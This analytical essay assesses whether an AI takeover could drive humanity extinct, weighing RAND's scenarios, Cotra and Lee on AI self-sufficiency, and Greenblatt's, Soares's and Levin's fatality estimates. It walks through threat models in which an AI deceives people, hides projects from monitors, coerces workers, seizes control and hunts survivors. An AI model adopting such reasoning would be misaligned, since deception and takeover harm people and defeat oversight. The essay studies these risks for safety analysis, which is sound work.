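The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The researchers thought that people could survive ordinary global warming by moving to cooler regions, but that a deliberate industrial effort to overheat the planet could leave nowhere habitable. Scattering would not protect people from this, so in Hanson's terms the cutoff is hard. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat", but they could not see what AI would contribute to it. Whoever attempted it would also have to hide an enormous project from international monitoring.

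Vermeer concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about and could not happen by accident in any of the three scenarios. But Vermeer also noted that an attacker might combine methods, so that one reached people whom another had missed, and that a remnant large enough to last might still die out because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The study also could not have proved its hypothesis by examining three kinds of threat, since an AI might use a fourth. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the methods they chose. This objection is fair, but researchers can't assess a method that hasn't been described. The objection gives us reason to be uncertain about extinction but does little to show that it is likely.

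Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that anyone who predicts extinction must support each of six steps separately: a dangerous use of AI has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, survival or recovery fails, and the result is extinction or another permanent loss. Evidence that AI could wreck the world's institutions would not prove the last steps. People are dispersed, rely on infrastructure to different degrees and may adapt, so something further would have to kill the survivors.

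This is a good test for arguments that jump from "very intelligent" to "everyone dies", but it can lead to miscalculated probabilities. The probability of each of the six steps has to assume that the earlier ones have already happened. An AI that has defeated every attempt to stop it is probably very capable, which makes the remaining steps more likely than they seemed at the start. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the whole chain would have a 1.6 per cent chance, but at 90 per cent a step it would have a 53 per cent chance. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, and they point out that some steps may happen together or not at all.

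### An AI that takes control first

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause extinction only if it met four requirements. It would have to aim to cause extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing for long enough to succeed, and keep running without people to maintain it. They thought someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four, perhaps without intending to.

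The Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI would not have to start by killing people, because conquerors seldom do. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. An AI that had gained control of humanity in a comparable way could then kill people by any method, without needing to hurry.

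An AI that takes control first does not need to plan extinction from the start. It might take power for some other purpose and decide only later to get rid of people. Its industries might also make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, which is what Soares expects. The RAND researchers wrote that extinction would not be plausible unless someone intended it, but they were describing their three scenarios, none of which involved a ruling AI slowly transforming the planet.

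Gaining control of physical systems is a serious obstacle for an AI that starts with none. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system that only produces text has few direct ways to act, although people who follow its advice can give it considerable influence. An AI that already ruled the world would control the power stations and factories, because controlling them is most of what ruling would involve.

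Taking control would also reduce the need for secrecy. In the RAND climate scenario, the plan fails if independent inspectors notice the project and governments stop it. If no independent governments remained, the AI would not need to hide the project. It might still need human workers, but it could coerce them instead of deceiving them.

The Observatory's reply therefore removes much of the difficulty RAND identified, but it does so by assuming a successful takeover, which itself needs explaining. The Dutch surrendered to an existing army, whereas an AI would first have to acquire one or find another way to make credible threats.

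The Dutch example also shows that control does not guarantee finding everyone. The occupiers hunted the country's Jews for years and murdered about three quarters of them, but thousands survived in hiding, many with help from their neighbours. The occupation ended after five years, however, while a permanent ruler could keep searching, and even a slow search would eventually find most hiding places. If an AI had a 1 per cent chance each year of discovering a particular community, the community would have a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden for a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of staying hidden for a thousand years. Survivors could outlast such a search only if they started new communities faster than the AI discovered existing ones, which would be hard if they had to avoid making fields, fires or roads visible from above.

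A common objection to the Observatory is that it never says how the AI would kill everyone. RAND named three methods and examined the obstacles to each, whereas a claim about "any method" is impossible to check. Defenders of the reply answer that rulers have committed genocide without advanced technology once they controlled a population. This is a good answer for people living under the AI's rule, whom it could count, disarm and move, but a weaker one for people in hiding, because the AI would still have to find them and controlling everyone else would only partly help.

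### What an AI would need in order to outlive people

Even if an AI took control first, it would still need to repair power stations without human help once people were dead. According to The Sociable, the RAND researchers expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments on both sides of the debate about AI risk, believes that superintelligence will arrive before machines that can sustain themselves, so if civilization collapsed, the AI would stop running while some people survived.

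In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a definition of the missing ability, self-sufficiency, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. By her definition, a population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers both software and physical equipment, including chips, power supplies and the robots that build and repair them.

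To keep running, the AIs would first need robots to maintain the electricity supply and the buildings that house their chips, and to replace parts as they wore out. For a while the AIs could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies ran on the same chips. After that they would need more hardware, which means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would run short of some materials and have to invent substitutes. Cotra thinks today's systems clearly cannot do all this.

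An AI would also need to be deployed, not just capable. Suppose that an AI knew how to run every part of the economy, but people still did the physical work of building power stations when a plague killed them all. The AI might be unable to build enough robots before the electricity failed. Cotra doubts that the gap between ability and deployment would last long, because she expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can.

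An AI would not need to be fully self-sufficient to kill the last survivors. It would only have to keep enough machines working to finish the search, and a stock of spare parts and a few well-protected power stations might be enough for some years. Only an AI that was indifferent to its own future could rely on such supplies, because any long-term aim would fail once its last chips stopped working and it could not make more. Cotra's milestone is therefore most relevant to AIs whose plans extend beyond the end of humanity.

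### How many people an AI still needs

Cotra considers it plausible that an AI could also take over the world while relying on human labour. It might use cameras and earpieces to tell people exactly what to do, so that they would need no special training. She debated the idea with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they agree that today's AI population probably depends on tens of millions of people.

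Such dependence would give an AI a strong practical reason to avoid near-extinction as well as extinction. Suppose that it needs 40 million essential workers and that a disease kills 99 per cent of humanity at random. About 83 million people would survive, but only 400,000 of them would be essential workers, and the mines, chip factories and AI would probably all fail. The AI could train replacements only if it could find the survivors, feed them and bring them together before its equipment broke down.

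This protection would weaken as machines took over more of the work. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI's dependence on resources that people control as something that can decline in stages. Cotra would like researchers to track how many people could disappear without affecting the AIs. If an AI needed only a few thousand workers, whether coerced or willing, they might be the only people it had a practical reason to keep alive. If fewer than 5,000 people survived, humanity would count as extinct under the convention that uses that threshold, even if these workers were still maintaining the machines.

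Lee thinks AI will need far more people than this for a long time. Many essential jobs are scattered across the world, such as replacing cables on telephone poles, moving through crawl spaces and working in a particular mine in Chile. A robot may do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person nearby for the rest. He thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people, even if they followed its instructions perfectly.

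*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which this dependence ends without people noticing. Two AI systems win a world war with the help of human allies and give the survivors a pleasant life. The AIs then secretly build a robot workforce and exterminate the survivors once they no longer need people to run the economy. The scenario shows why survivors under an AI's rule could not infer from decades of good treatment that they were safe, though it is fictional and gives no evidence of how likely such events are.

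### When machines could do without people

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it will exist within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never exist.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks that present machines are far from matching the human hand, which can sense touch in great detail and apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Robots also wear out, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week is of little use to most employers. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots. He bases this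 partly on simpler machines, such as a delivery robot he had reported on six years before the debate, which worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere but still hasn't.

Cotra thinks robots are limited mainly by their minds rather than their bodies. If so, a sufficiently capable AI could make much better use of existing robot bodies. She also thinks superintelligent AI might avoid the need for large robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but he thinks the research could take decades. This possibility makes it hard to give a confident minimum date, because the number of robots cannot be used to predict how soon such machines might be invented.

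They also disagree about practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know how particular machines behave and how to correct them. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs to do these jobs because it is profitable, and that more capable AIs will learn unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. Lee's argument seems stronger against a sudden attack than against an AI that took control and waited, since it could make the workers teach its machines before it killed them.

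Damon Binder, who studies AI risks at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, is more concerned with how quickly the economy could grow once AI could do all the mental work that people do. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that such an AI could also operate robots. Binder uses American government data on what 402 industries buy from one another, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. A shortage of workers limits growth today, but an economy that could build robots to do the work could put most of its output into making more machines. Binder calculates that such an economy could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

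The early stages would be slower because there are few robots and few machines to make them. Binder estimates that total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar process in which machines mine materials, assemble robots and build factories, power plants and chips through many doublings, without being limited by human labour.

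Binder's argument about growth does not show that a fast-growing machine economy could survive without people. He points out that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That is a good reason to think the remaining human tasks would not prevent an industrial boom. But if even one of those tasks is essential and everyone who does it dies, the machines will eventually stop. The boom could therefore begin years before an AI could kill everyone without endangering itself. Binder expects machines to take over the last tasks by the time the economy has grown 20-fold, which is plausible, but his data cannot show this.

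### Robots in late 2026

Robots are still far from able to run an economy, but their numbers are rising quickly. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025. About 70 per cent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect training data. The share doing real work rose from about 16 to 30 per cent, but each deployment Sellers describes involves one task in one controlled area. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains by 2028.

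Manufacturers are preparing to make many more robots. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) describes a nearly complete production line that could make a million robots a year, although Elon Musk expects reaching that rate to take a year or longer. Samsung, which makes chips as well as phones, plans to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, according to *Андроиды выходят на смену* (Vedomosti, 2026), which also notes that humanoid robots still need people around them.

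Humanoid robots are slow and uneven at manual work. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese factory where humanoids take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15. The article puts jobs such as welding and fitting a car's wiring at least eight years away. In Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini Robotics 2 model, a robot succeeded 92 per cent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 per cent of the time at screwing one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Robot software is improving quickly, so these figures are a better guide to which tasks are difficult than to what the newest robots can do.

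Some robots already help build the computers that AI runs on. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that a Shanghai factory uses robotic arms to install memory cards in servers. Installing memory cards is a small part of the chain that Cotra describes, and much simpler than making the chips, but AI companies have a strong financial reason to automate the rest.

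The number of humanoid robots depends heavily on whether production keeps growing, as a rough projection shows. If manufacturers made 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, they would make 800,000 in 2030, close to IDC's forecast of more than 750,000. By the end of 2036 they would have made just over 100 million in total. That is the lower end of Lee's range and happens to fit Cotra's ten-year forecast.

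The poor durability that concerns Lee would change the date less than one might expect. There would be 100 million working robots in 2037 if each lasted only a year, and in 2043 if each lasted only a week. But Lee could reply that nobody would buy millions of robots that break within a week, so production would stop doubling long before 2043. Few industries double every year for a decade. An AI would also still depend on people if the 100 million robots could not do the essential jobs.

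### Which AIs the difficulty constrains

The difficulty of killing everyone strongly constrains any AI that has not taken control and still depends on people. If such an AI attacked, it might kill billions, but its power supply would probably fail before it reached the last survivors. Those survivors would then be in the same position as people after Parfit's nuclear war, with no enemy hunting them.

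An AI that had taken control but still needed tens of millions of workers would have a reason to keep them alive. That reason would restrain it only if it understood its dependence and cared about its own future. People can make an AI likely to fail by refusing to automate essential work, but they cannot be sure that it will recognize this before it attacks. Its dependence also would not protect anyone whose work it did not need.

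How long this restraint will last is very uncertain. Cotra's forecast implies that it will probably end by 2036, while Lee's implies that it will probably last until well after 2046. Giving the two forecasts equal weight puts the chance of self-sufficient AI by 2036 at a quarter or more. Lee has good reasons for caution about robots, but he accepts that AIs may have the necessary mental abilities within ten years. If they do, much of the remaining protection would come from a shortage of reliable machines, which companies are already spending heavily to overcome.

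A self-sufficient AI that ruled the world would only have to find the people who had escaped its control. Remote communities might hide from it for years or even generations, but they would be less likely to survive with each century it kept searching. Their numbers and dispersal would delay extinction more than prevent it, and how long they survived would depend mainly on whether the AI had any reason to look for them.

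## Whether an AI in control would want people dead or alive

Once an AI had taken over the world and no longer needed human workers, the lives of any survivors would depend mainly on what it wanted. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes three ways an AI takeover could cause mass death. The AI might kill people to gain or keep power, its industries might kill them as a by-product, or it might want them dead.

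### Killing to win or keep power

How many people an AI kills while taking power probably depends on how strong it is. A weak AI may have to threaten governments and carry out some of the threats, or release a disease to stop people from fighting back. A much stronger one could win without killing many people, and might avoid bloodshed to keep its human allies. Several rogue AIs would be more dangerous than one, since one of them might gain from a pandemic even if the others did not. A failed takeover could also kill millions before another attempt succeeded.

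Human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people, which Greenblatt finds somewhat reassuring about an AI takeover. Critics reply that a general who seizes a country wants people to rule and foreign customers for its minerals, whereas an AI may need neither. The comparison seems fair for an AI that still depends on tens of millions of human workers, but it is a poor guide to one with enough robots to replace them.

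An AI might go on killing people after it had won. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them all for signs of a rival project. Christiano, commenting on the post, doubts that this would worry an AI with a large lead. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could guard against people using much less than a trillionth of its resources, and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from them.

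Both could be right about different AIs. An AI would have a strong reason to kill possible rivals if its lead were narrow, but hardly any if its lead were huge. The reason would also weaken as the number of survivors fell, because 5,000 farmers could not build a superintelligence. But it would return if their descendants regained factories and laboratories. An AI that tolerated survivors only because they were harmless would therefore let them live but prevent them from rebuilding.

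### Killing as a by-product

AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that an AI could kill people in remote communities without being hostile to them or even noticing them. It responds to the view that an AI would ignore these communities because they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and immunity can stop an epidemic, but an AI's industries could keep growing until they ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. Along the way, they might cover the land with power stations and data centres, scorch it with waste heat, or take the planet apart for raw materials.

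Waste heat alone could make this happen quickly. People now use roughly 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's industries on Earth ran on nuclear fusion, they would release as much heat as the sunlight supplies after about 13 doublings of today's power use. The planet would have to warm by roughly 50°C to radiate that extra heat into space. At one doubling a year, Binder's calculated pace for an economy run by robots, this would take about 13 years. The heat would reach every island and valley, as in RAND's climate scenario, but it could be an unintended side effect of industry rather than a deliberate attack.

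Soares adds that leaving the Earth itself alone would not be enough, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). Christiano considers a ruined climate much more important, and more plausible, than the Dyson sphere.

AISafety.info's answer assumes that the AI has complete control and cares only about something alien to people. The answer allows that people might survive if someone stopped the takeover partway, or if the AI cared about them just a little. Greenblatt agrees with the answer for an AI that has no reason at all to keep people alive. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they disliked change. But if several AIs shared power, the others would have to restrain any that wanted to expand quickly. Even then, people might die as a side effect of whatever else the AIs were doing.

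### Wanting people dead

Training could also give an AI aims that directly concern people, since people feature prominently in what it learns from. It might want them dead or want to change them. Greenblatt counts some changes as death, such as rewiring everyone's brain so that they approve of the AI. He thinks aims that directly concern people are unlikely to last, because an AI that reflected on them would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive. Someone might also threaten to harm people to extract something from a third party that cares about them, which could lead to outcomes worse than death.

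Greenblatt's numbers depend on his definition of extinction, which is that a takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years. He counts people as dead if an AI has rewritten their minds against their will, even if their bodies are still alive, but not if they have willingly become computer simulations of their own brains.

### What sparing people would cost

Greenblatt's case for survival starts from how little an AI would lose by keeping people alive. An AI could let its industries grow until they were able to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume growing. He expects this to delay growth by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. A delay matters to the AI because the universe is expanding, which moves distant galaxies permanently out of reach. If the reachable universe shrank by one part in five billion a year, for example, a month's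 delay would put one part in 60 billion of it out of reach.

He estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually control. Preserving the whole Earth would take more than sheltering its people, but probably still less than a billionth. Storing people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. Christiano's estimates are similar. The options that use the fewest resources would save people but not the natural world, and an AI with a very slight preference for human survival might still boil the oceans.

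Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that something is not worth doing just because it takes few resources. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere to let that light through would be like the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford a $77 gift, but he does not give one to everyone who wants it.

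Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could keep their sunlight by trading with the AI. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the stronger one might still gain more by taking the other's land. After cars made horses less useful, a horse's work was not always worth its feed. An AI could presumably use the Earth's sunlight to produce more of what it wanted than people could.

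This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system makes people safe, but Greenblatt and Christiano do not make that claim. They accept that an AI would need some motive to keep people alive, and say that a tiny one might be enough because doing so would take few resources. Yudkowsky's own figures support them on the resources needed. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs around 800 gigawatts in total, a very small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

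### Whether an AI would care a little

Christiano thinks tiny motives of this kind are common. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that to protect nature, respect gods they do not believe in, or avoid the deaths of strangers. Humans are the only minds so far known to be able to build a civilization, and they care slightly about many weaker creatures. AIs also learn from human writing, and their developers train them to behave kindly. Christiano therefore finds it hard to see how anyone could be 90 per cent confident that an AI would not care at all.

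Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that a very small amount of care would be enough to spare people. But he argues that an AI would need the right idea of caring for people before it could give that idea a small weight, just as someone would have to write all of Windows 11 even if a computer ran it only a tiny fraction of the time.

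*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI's other preferences would distort a small preference for people. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked people might want to edit them too. It might grant every wish, and humanity would die the first time someone wished for it. It might govern people forever by the values of the 2020s, or decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

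These examples are better evidence that people would not flourish than that they would all die, because in several of them humanity survives, though under strange or cruel conditions. Christiano argues that a person trying to help weaker creatures would normally stop if the creatures strongly objected. An AI would not need a perfect understanding of human good to notice that people do not want to die. In a longer exchange with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them. The supplement's section *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* still calls extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival and treats the other outcomes as niche cases.

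One reader of Greenblatt's notes made a different objection, that caring slightly about people need not mean giving them a slight share of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents does not spend 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. They just buy peaches. Let H be the value the AI places on humanity's survival, V the value it could get from using everything for its other aims, and c the share it would have to give up. If the value of those aims rises in proportion to the resources spent on them, the AI spares people only if:

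H > cV

A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. If saving humanity meant giving up that much, an AI that valued humanity as highly as a million stars would let it die.

Greenblatt answers that by slight caring he means a willingness to give up that small share, however large it is in absolute terms. He thinks such motives are natural, since even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not exterminate an alien species to gain one more galaxy. The reader thought this natural in humans but a bad fit for AIs that learn by maximizing rewards. People have both kinds of motive. They give a regular share of their income to some causes and drop others when something better comes along. Which kind a superintelligence would have is perhaps the most important unknown in the dispute, because the fact that it would be sacrificing only one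 billionth is reassuring only if it cares about the share rather than the absolute amount.

### Trade with others who care

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them because someone else would reward it. It might meet aliens who valued humanity's survival and would reward the AI for ensuring it. It might also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do, and each does what the other wants because it expects the same in return. For example, an AI might spare people because it predicts that humans who kept control in another, unreachable world would devote resources there to the AI's aims in return.

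In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that humanity, if it succeeds in building a safe superintelligence, should run many simulations of worlds that are about to build AI. An AI that takes over a simulated world would receive ten real planets if it leaves the people there in peace, and at most a computer to run on if it harms them.

An AI that took over the real world would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Let p be the probability it gives to being in one. By sparing the Earth it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is not. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare people if:

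10p > 1 − p

which holds when p is above one in 11, or about 9 per cent. If the reward were 1,000 planets, a probability of just over 0.1 per cent would be enough.

Soares has raised several objections to such bargains. One is that humanity might succeed in so few worlds that it could offer very little. If success depended on 75 coin tosses all going the right way, its chance would be about one in 40 billion trillion, and the successful humans would struggle to secure even one star for the others. Matolcsi replies that the bargain can include every world that shared our history until 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled. Soares also doubts that the successful humans could guess what an unknown AI valued, which might be paperclips or giant gold obelisks. In the simulations they would not have to guess, because they could hand over the planets for the AI to use as it liked. Finally,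 Soares thinks they would find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi answers that a few willing people could provide enough, and promises to be one of them.

These replies answer the objections as Soares put them, but the plan is also weak because the AI has to commit to sparing people before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is real. Some AIs might prefer to find out first, and others might give no weight to rewards from people they will never meet. The buyers might also want something other than free and living people, such as frozen copies to study. Nobody has observed an acausal trade. Soares says a closely related theory has looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examined it. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks trade of some kind accounts for about 60 per cent of the chance that an AI would have a small motive to spare people, and attributes the other 40 per cent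 to AIs caring for their own reasons.

If many AIs shared the world, they might spare people to protect their own property. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs would not kill or rob people, because doing so would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to the AIs themselves. Each AI might fear becoming the next victim. That fear could help to prevent a takeover, but it would protect people less after one, when AIs would already have seized power without suffering for it. A single AI in control would not have this reason to spare people, because it would have no equals whose trust it needed to keep.

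### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt's figures are all conditional on a successful takeover. He gives an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 per cent that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough.

Christiano gives three reasons why an AI might not save people. The AI might be impatient, so that a month's delay would lose it far more than a billionth of what it wanted. Several AIs might be racing one another, and any that stopped to build shelters would fall behind. A few days' delay would hardly matter to the AIs as a group, but it could determine which of them gets most of the resources. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The AI might also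 never get round to saving people, just as large organizations rarely attend to very small priorities that would take few resources.

Greenblatt then allows for a 30 per cent chance that the AI would care much more about people and devote over a thousandth of its resources to them, which lowers the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 per cent. He also takes into account that some AIs might not want rapid growth. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

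| Route | Effect on people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| Wanting people dead | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| Winning or keeping power | 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industry has not already killed everyone. The three chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. If the three routes were independent, the total would be lower, at 22 per cent, because more than one could lead to extinction in the same future. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points. In expectation, about half of the people now alive would therefore die. He doubts that moderate disagreement about these figures should change what anyone does.

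That average combines futures in which everyone dies with futures in which few people do, so it does not mean that half of humanity would probably die. It also implies that a small remnant is unlikely. Greenblatt expects industrial growth to kill a large share of people, but not everyone, in 10 per cent of cases, adding about seven percentage points to average deaths. In a typical case of this kind, about 70 per cent of people would therefore die, leaving some 2.5 billion alive. An AI willing to build shelters for a few thousand people could usually build them for billions, so survivors would be few mainly if most people had died before the shelters were ready.

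The estimates depend above all on the 85 per cent. Another of Greenblatt's readers accepted the general argument but gave only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little, counting both their own preferences and trade. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let m be the chance of some motive to spare people. Suppose that industry kills everyone if there is no motive and leaves survivors if there is one, and that Greenblatt is right about the other two routes. Then:

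P(extinction | takeover) = 1 − (0.96 × 0.95 × m)

| Chance of some motive to spare people (m) | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 12.5% (the reader's figure) | 89% |

In a later discussion Greenblatt gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to keep people alive, and a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough incentive to do so. The chance of at least one would be 84 per cent if the two were independent, but Greenblatt accepts that they are related, since evidence that people would not bother to rescue others would count against both. The 75 per cent also assumes that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody offers it more for a different outcome. The combined figure should therefore be lower, and he has become a little less optimistic. He now gives about a 35 per cent chance that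 industry kills more than half of humanity, and about 25 per cent for something effectively like extinction.

### Levin's two clusters

John Clark Levin disagrees with much of Greenblatt's argument and expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29 per cent chance that AI causes extinction or leaves only a tiny fraction of humanity alive in captivity, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent.

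These three figures cover all futures, including those in which no AI takes over, so they are not comparable with Greenblatt's. Levin gives only one figure that is conditional on takeover, which is that about 89 per cent of people would die on average. This matches the other three if takeovers happen in 37 per cent of futures (the 29 and the 8 combined) and the middle group loses half its people:

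(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 = 0.89

This calculation leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 points, the average would fall to 70 per cent.

| Estimate | Figure | Conditional on takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: extinction | 25% | Yes |
| Greenblatt: average share of people killed | 50% | Yes |
| Levin: extinction or a tiny captive remnant | 29% | No |
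| Levin: 1 to 99% of people killed | 8% | No |
| Levin: under 1% of people killed | 63% | No |
| Levin: average share of people killed | 89% | Yes |

Levin compares the outcomes to airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35 or 50 per cent. Planes crash at many speeds and angles, but only a narrow range of these kills about half the passengers. Levin thinks that similarly, only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity.

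The comparison works best for industrial growth. Passengers share one cabin and one impact, much as everyone on Earth shares an atmosphere. If the planet were 50°C hotter, few people outside shelters would survive. The comparison works less well for wars, diseases and manhunts, because people differ greatly in how exposed they are. Even the German occupiers' hunt for Dutch Jews left survivors. The comparison also does not support odds as lopsided as Levin's. About half of fatal crashes leave someone alive, but in Levin's figures total or near-total death is more than three times as likely as a death toll between 1 and 99 per cent.

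Unlike a crash, an AI could also have preferences about survivors. Even a slight wish to keep people alive could lead it to aim for a result that a process without preferences would be unlikely to produce. This would not necessarily put much probability in the middle of Levin's range, since the AI might shelter nearly everyone or keep only a small sample. But it would affect how the probability divides between the two clusters, which matters more here than how much falls between them.

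Levin also makes arguments that do not depend on the comparison. One is that people who saw that an AI was about to boil the oceans would fight, and would either stop it or give it a reason to exterminate them. Another is that societies tend to hold out and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. These arguments make sense for an AI still struggling for control. They are weaker once it has effectively all power, because it could then defeat resistance without killing everyone who might resist.

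The strongest objection to Greenblatt's estimates is that a rogue AI may not be rational. Levin says that when current AIs defy people, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a deranged or malicious character. A superintelligence with similar faults might kill everyone even if that greatly harmed its own interests, in which case it would hardly matter how little it would give up by sparing them. Greenblatt allows for irrational AIs, but mainly for ones that neglect a small priority. If Levin is right, Greenblatt should give more weight to the possibility that an AI wants people dead, to which he assigns only 4 of his 25 points.

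None of these probabilities comes from a measurement. Nobody can yet observe what a superintelligence wants, whether its small preferences would survive as it changed itself, or whether it would act on a bargain with people in another world. Current AIs provide some evidence about what training produces, but none has held uncontested power. In an earlier discussion, Greenblatt put the chance of extinction after a takeover at about one in three, then lowered it to at most one in five. He later raised it to one in four in his notes.

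## What survival under an AI's control would be worth

If the estimate in Greenblatt's notes is right, then in three out of four AI takeovers, some people would survive. How much their survival is worth depends on what the AI does with them afterwards.

An asteroid strikes once, and an epidemic ends when it runs short of people to infect. Survivors of either face several hard years, but then their prospects improve as they plant crops, have children and find one another. A misaligned AI that had taken over would still be running through those years and afterward. It might hold the survivors captive or occupy the land they need. If it tolerated them only while they were harmless, recovery would endanger them, because lights, roads and factories would show the AI where people were becoming a threat again.

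### The recovery chance while the AI is still running

In this case the recovery chance, q, is a product of three chances, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have come true:

q = P(the AI leaves a remnant alive) × P(the remnant is or becomes free of the AI) × P(it rebuilds)

With numbers invented for the example, this might be:

0.75 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.03

The 0.75 happens to match Greenblatt's estimate, and 0.8 is plausible for tens of millions of people rebuilding without help. The 0.05 rests only on the thought that an AI able to defeat humanity could probably keep control of the survivors.

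| Change to the example | Recovery chance (q) |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| The AI is certain to leave a remnant alive | 4% |
| A free remnant is certain to rebuild | 3.75% |
| Both of these are certain | 5% |
| The chance of freedom is 20% | 12% |
| The chance of freedom is 50% | 30% |
| Freedom is certain | 60% |

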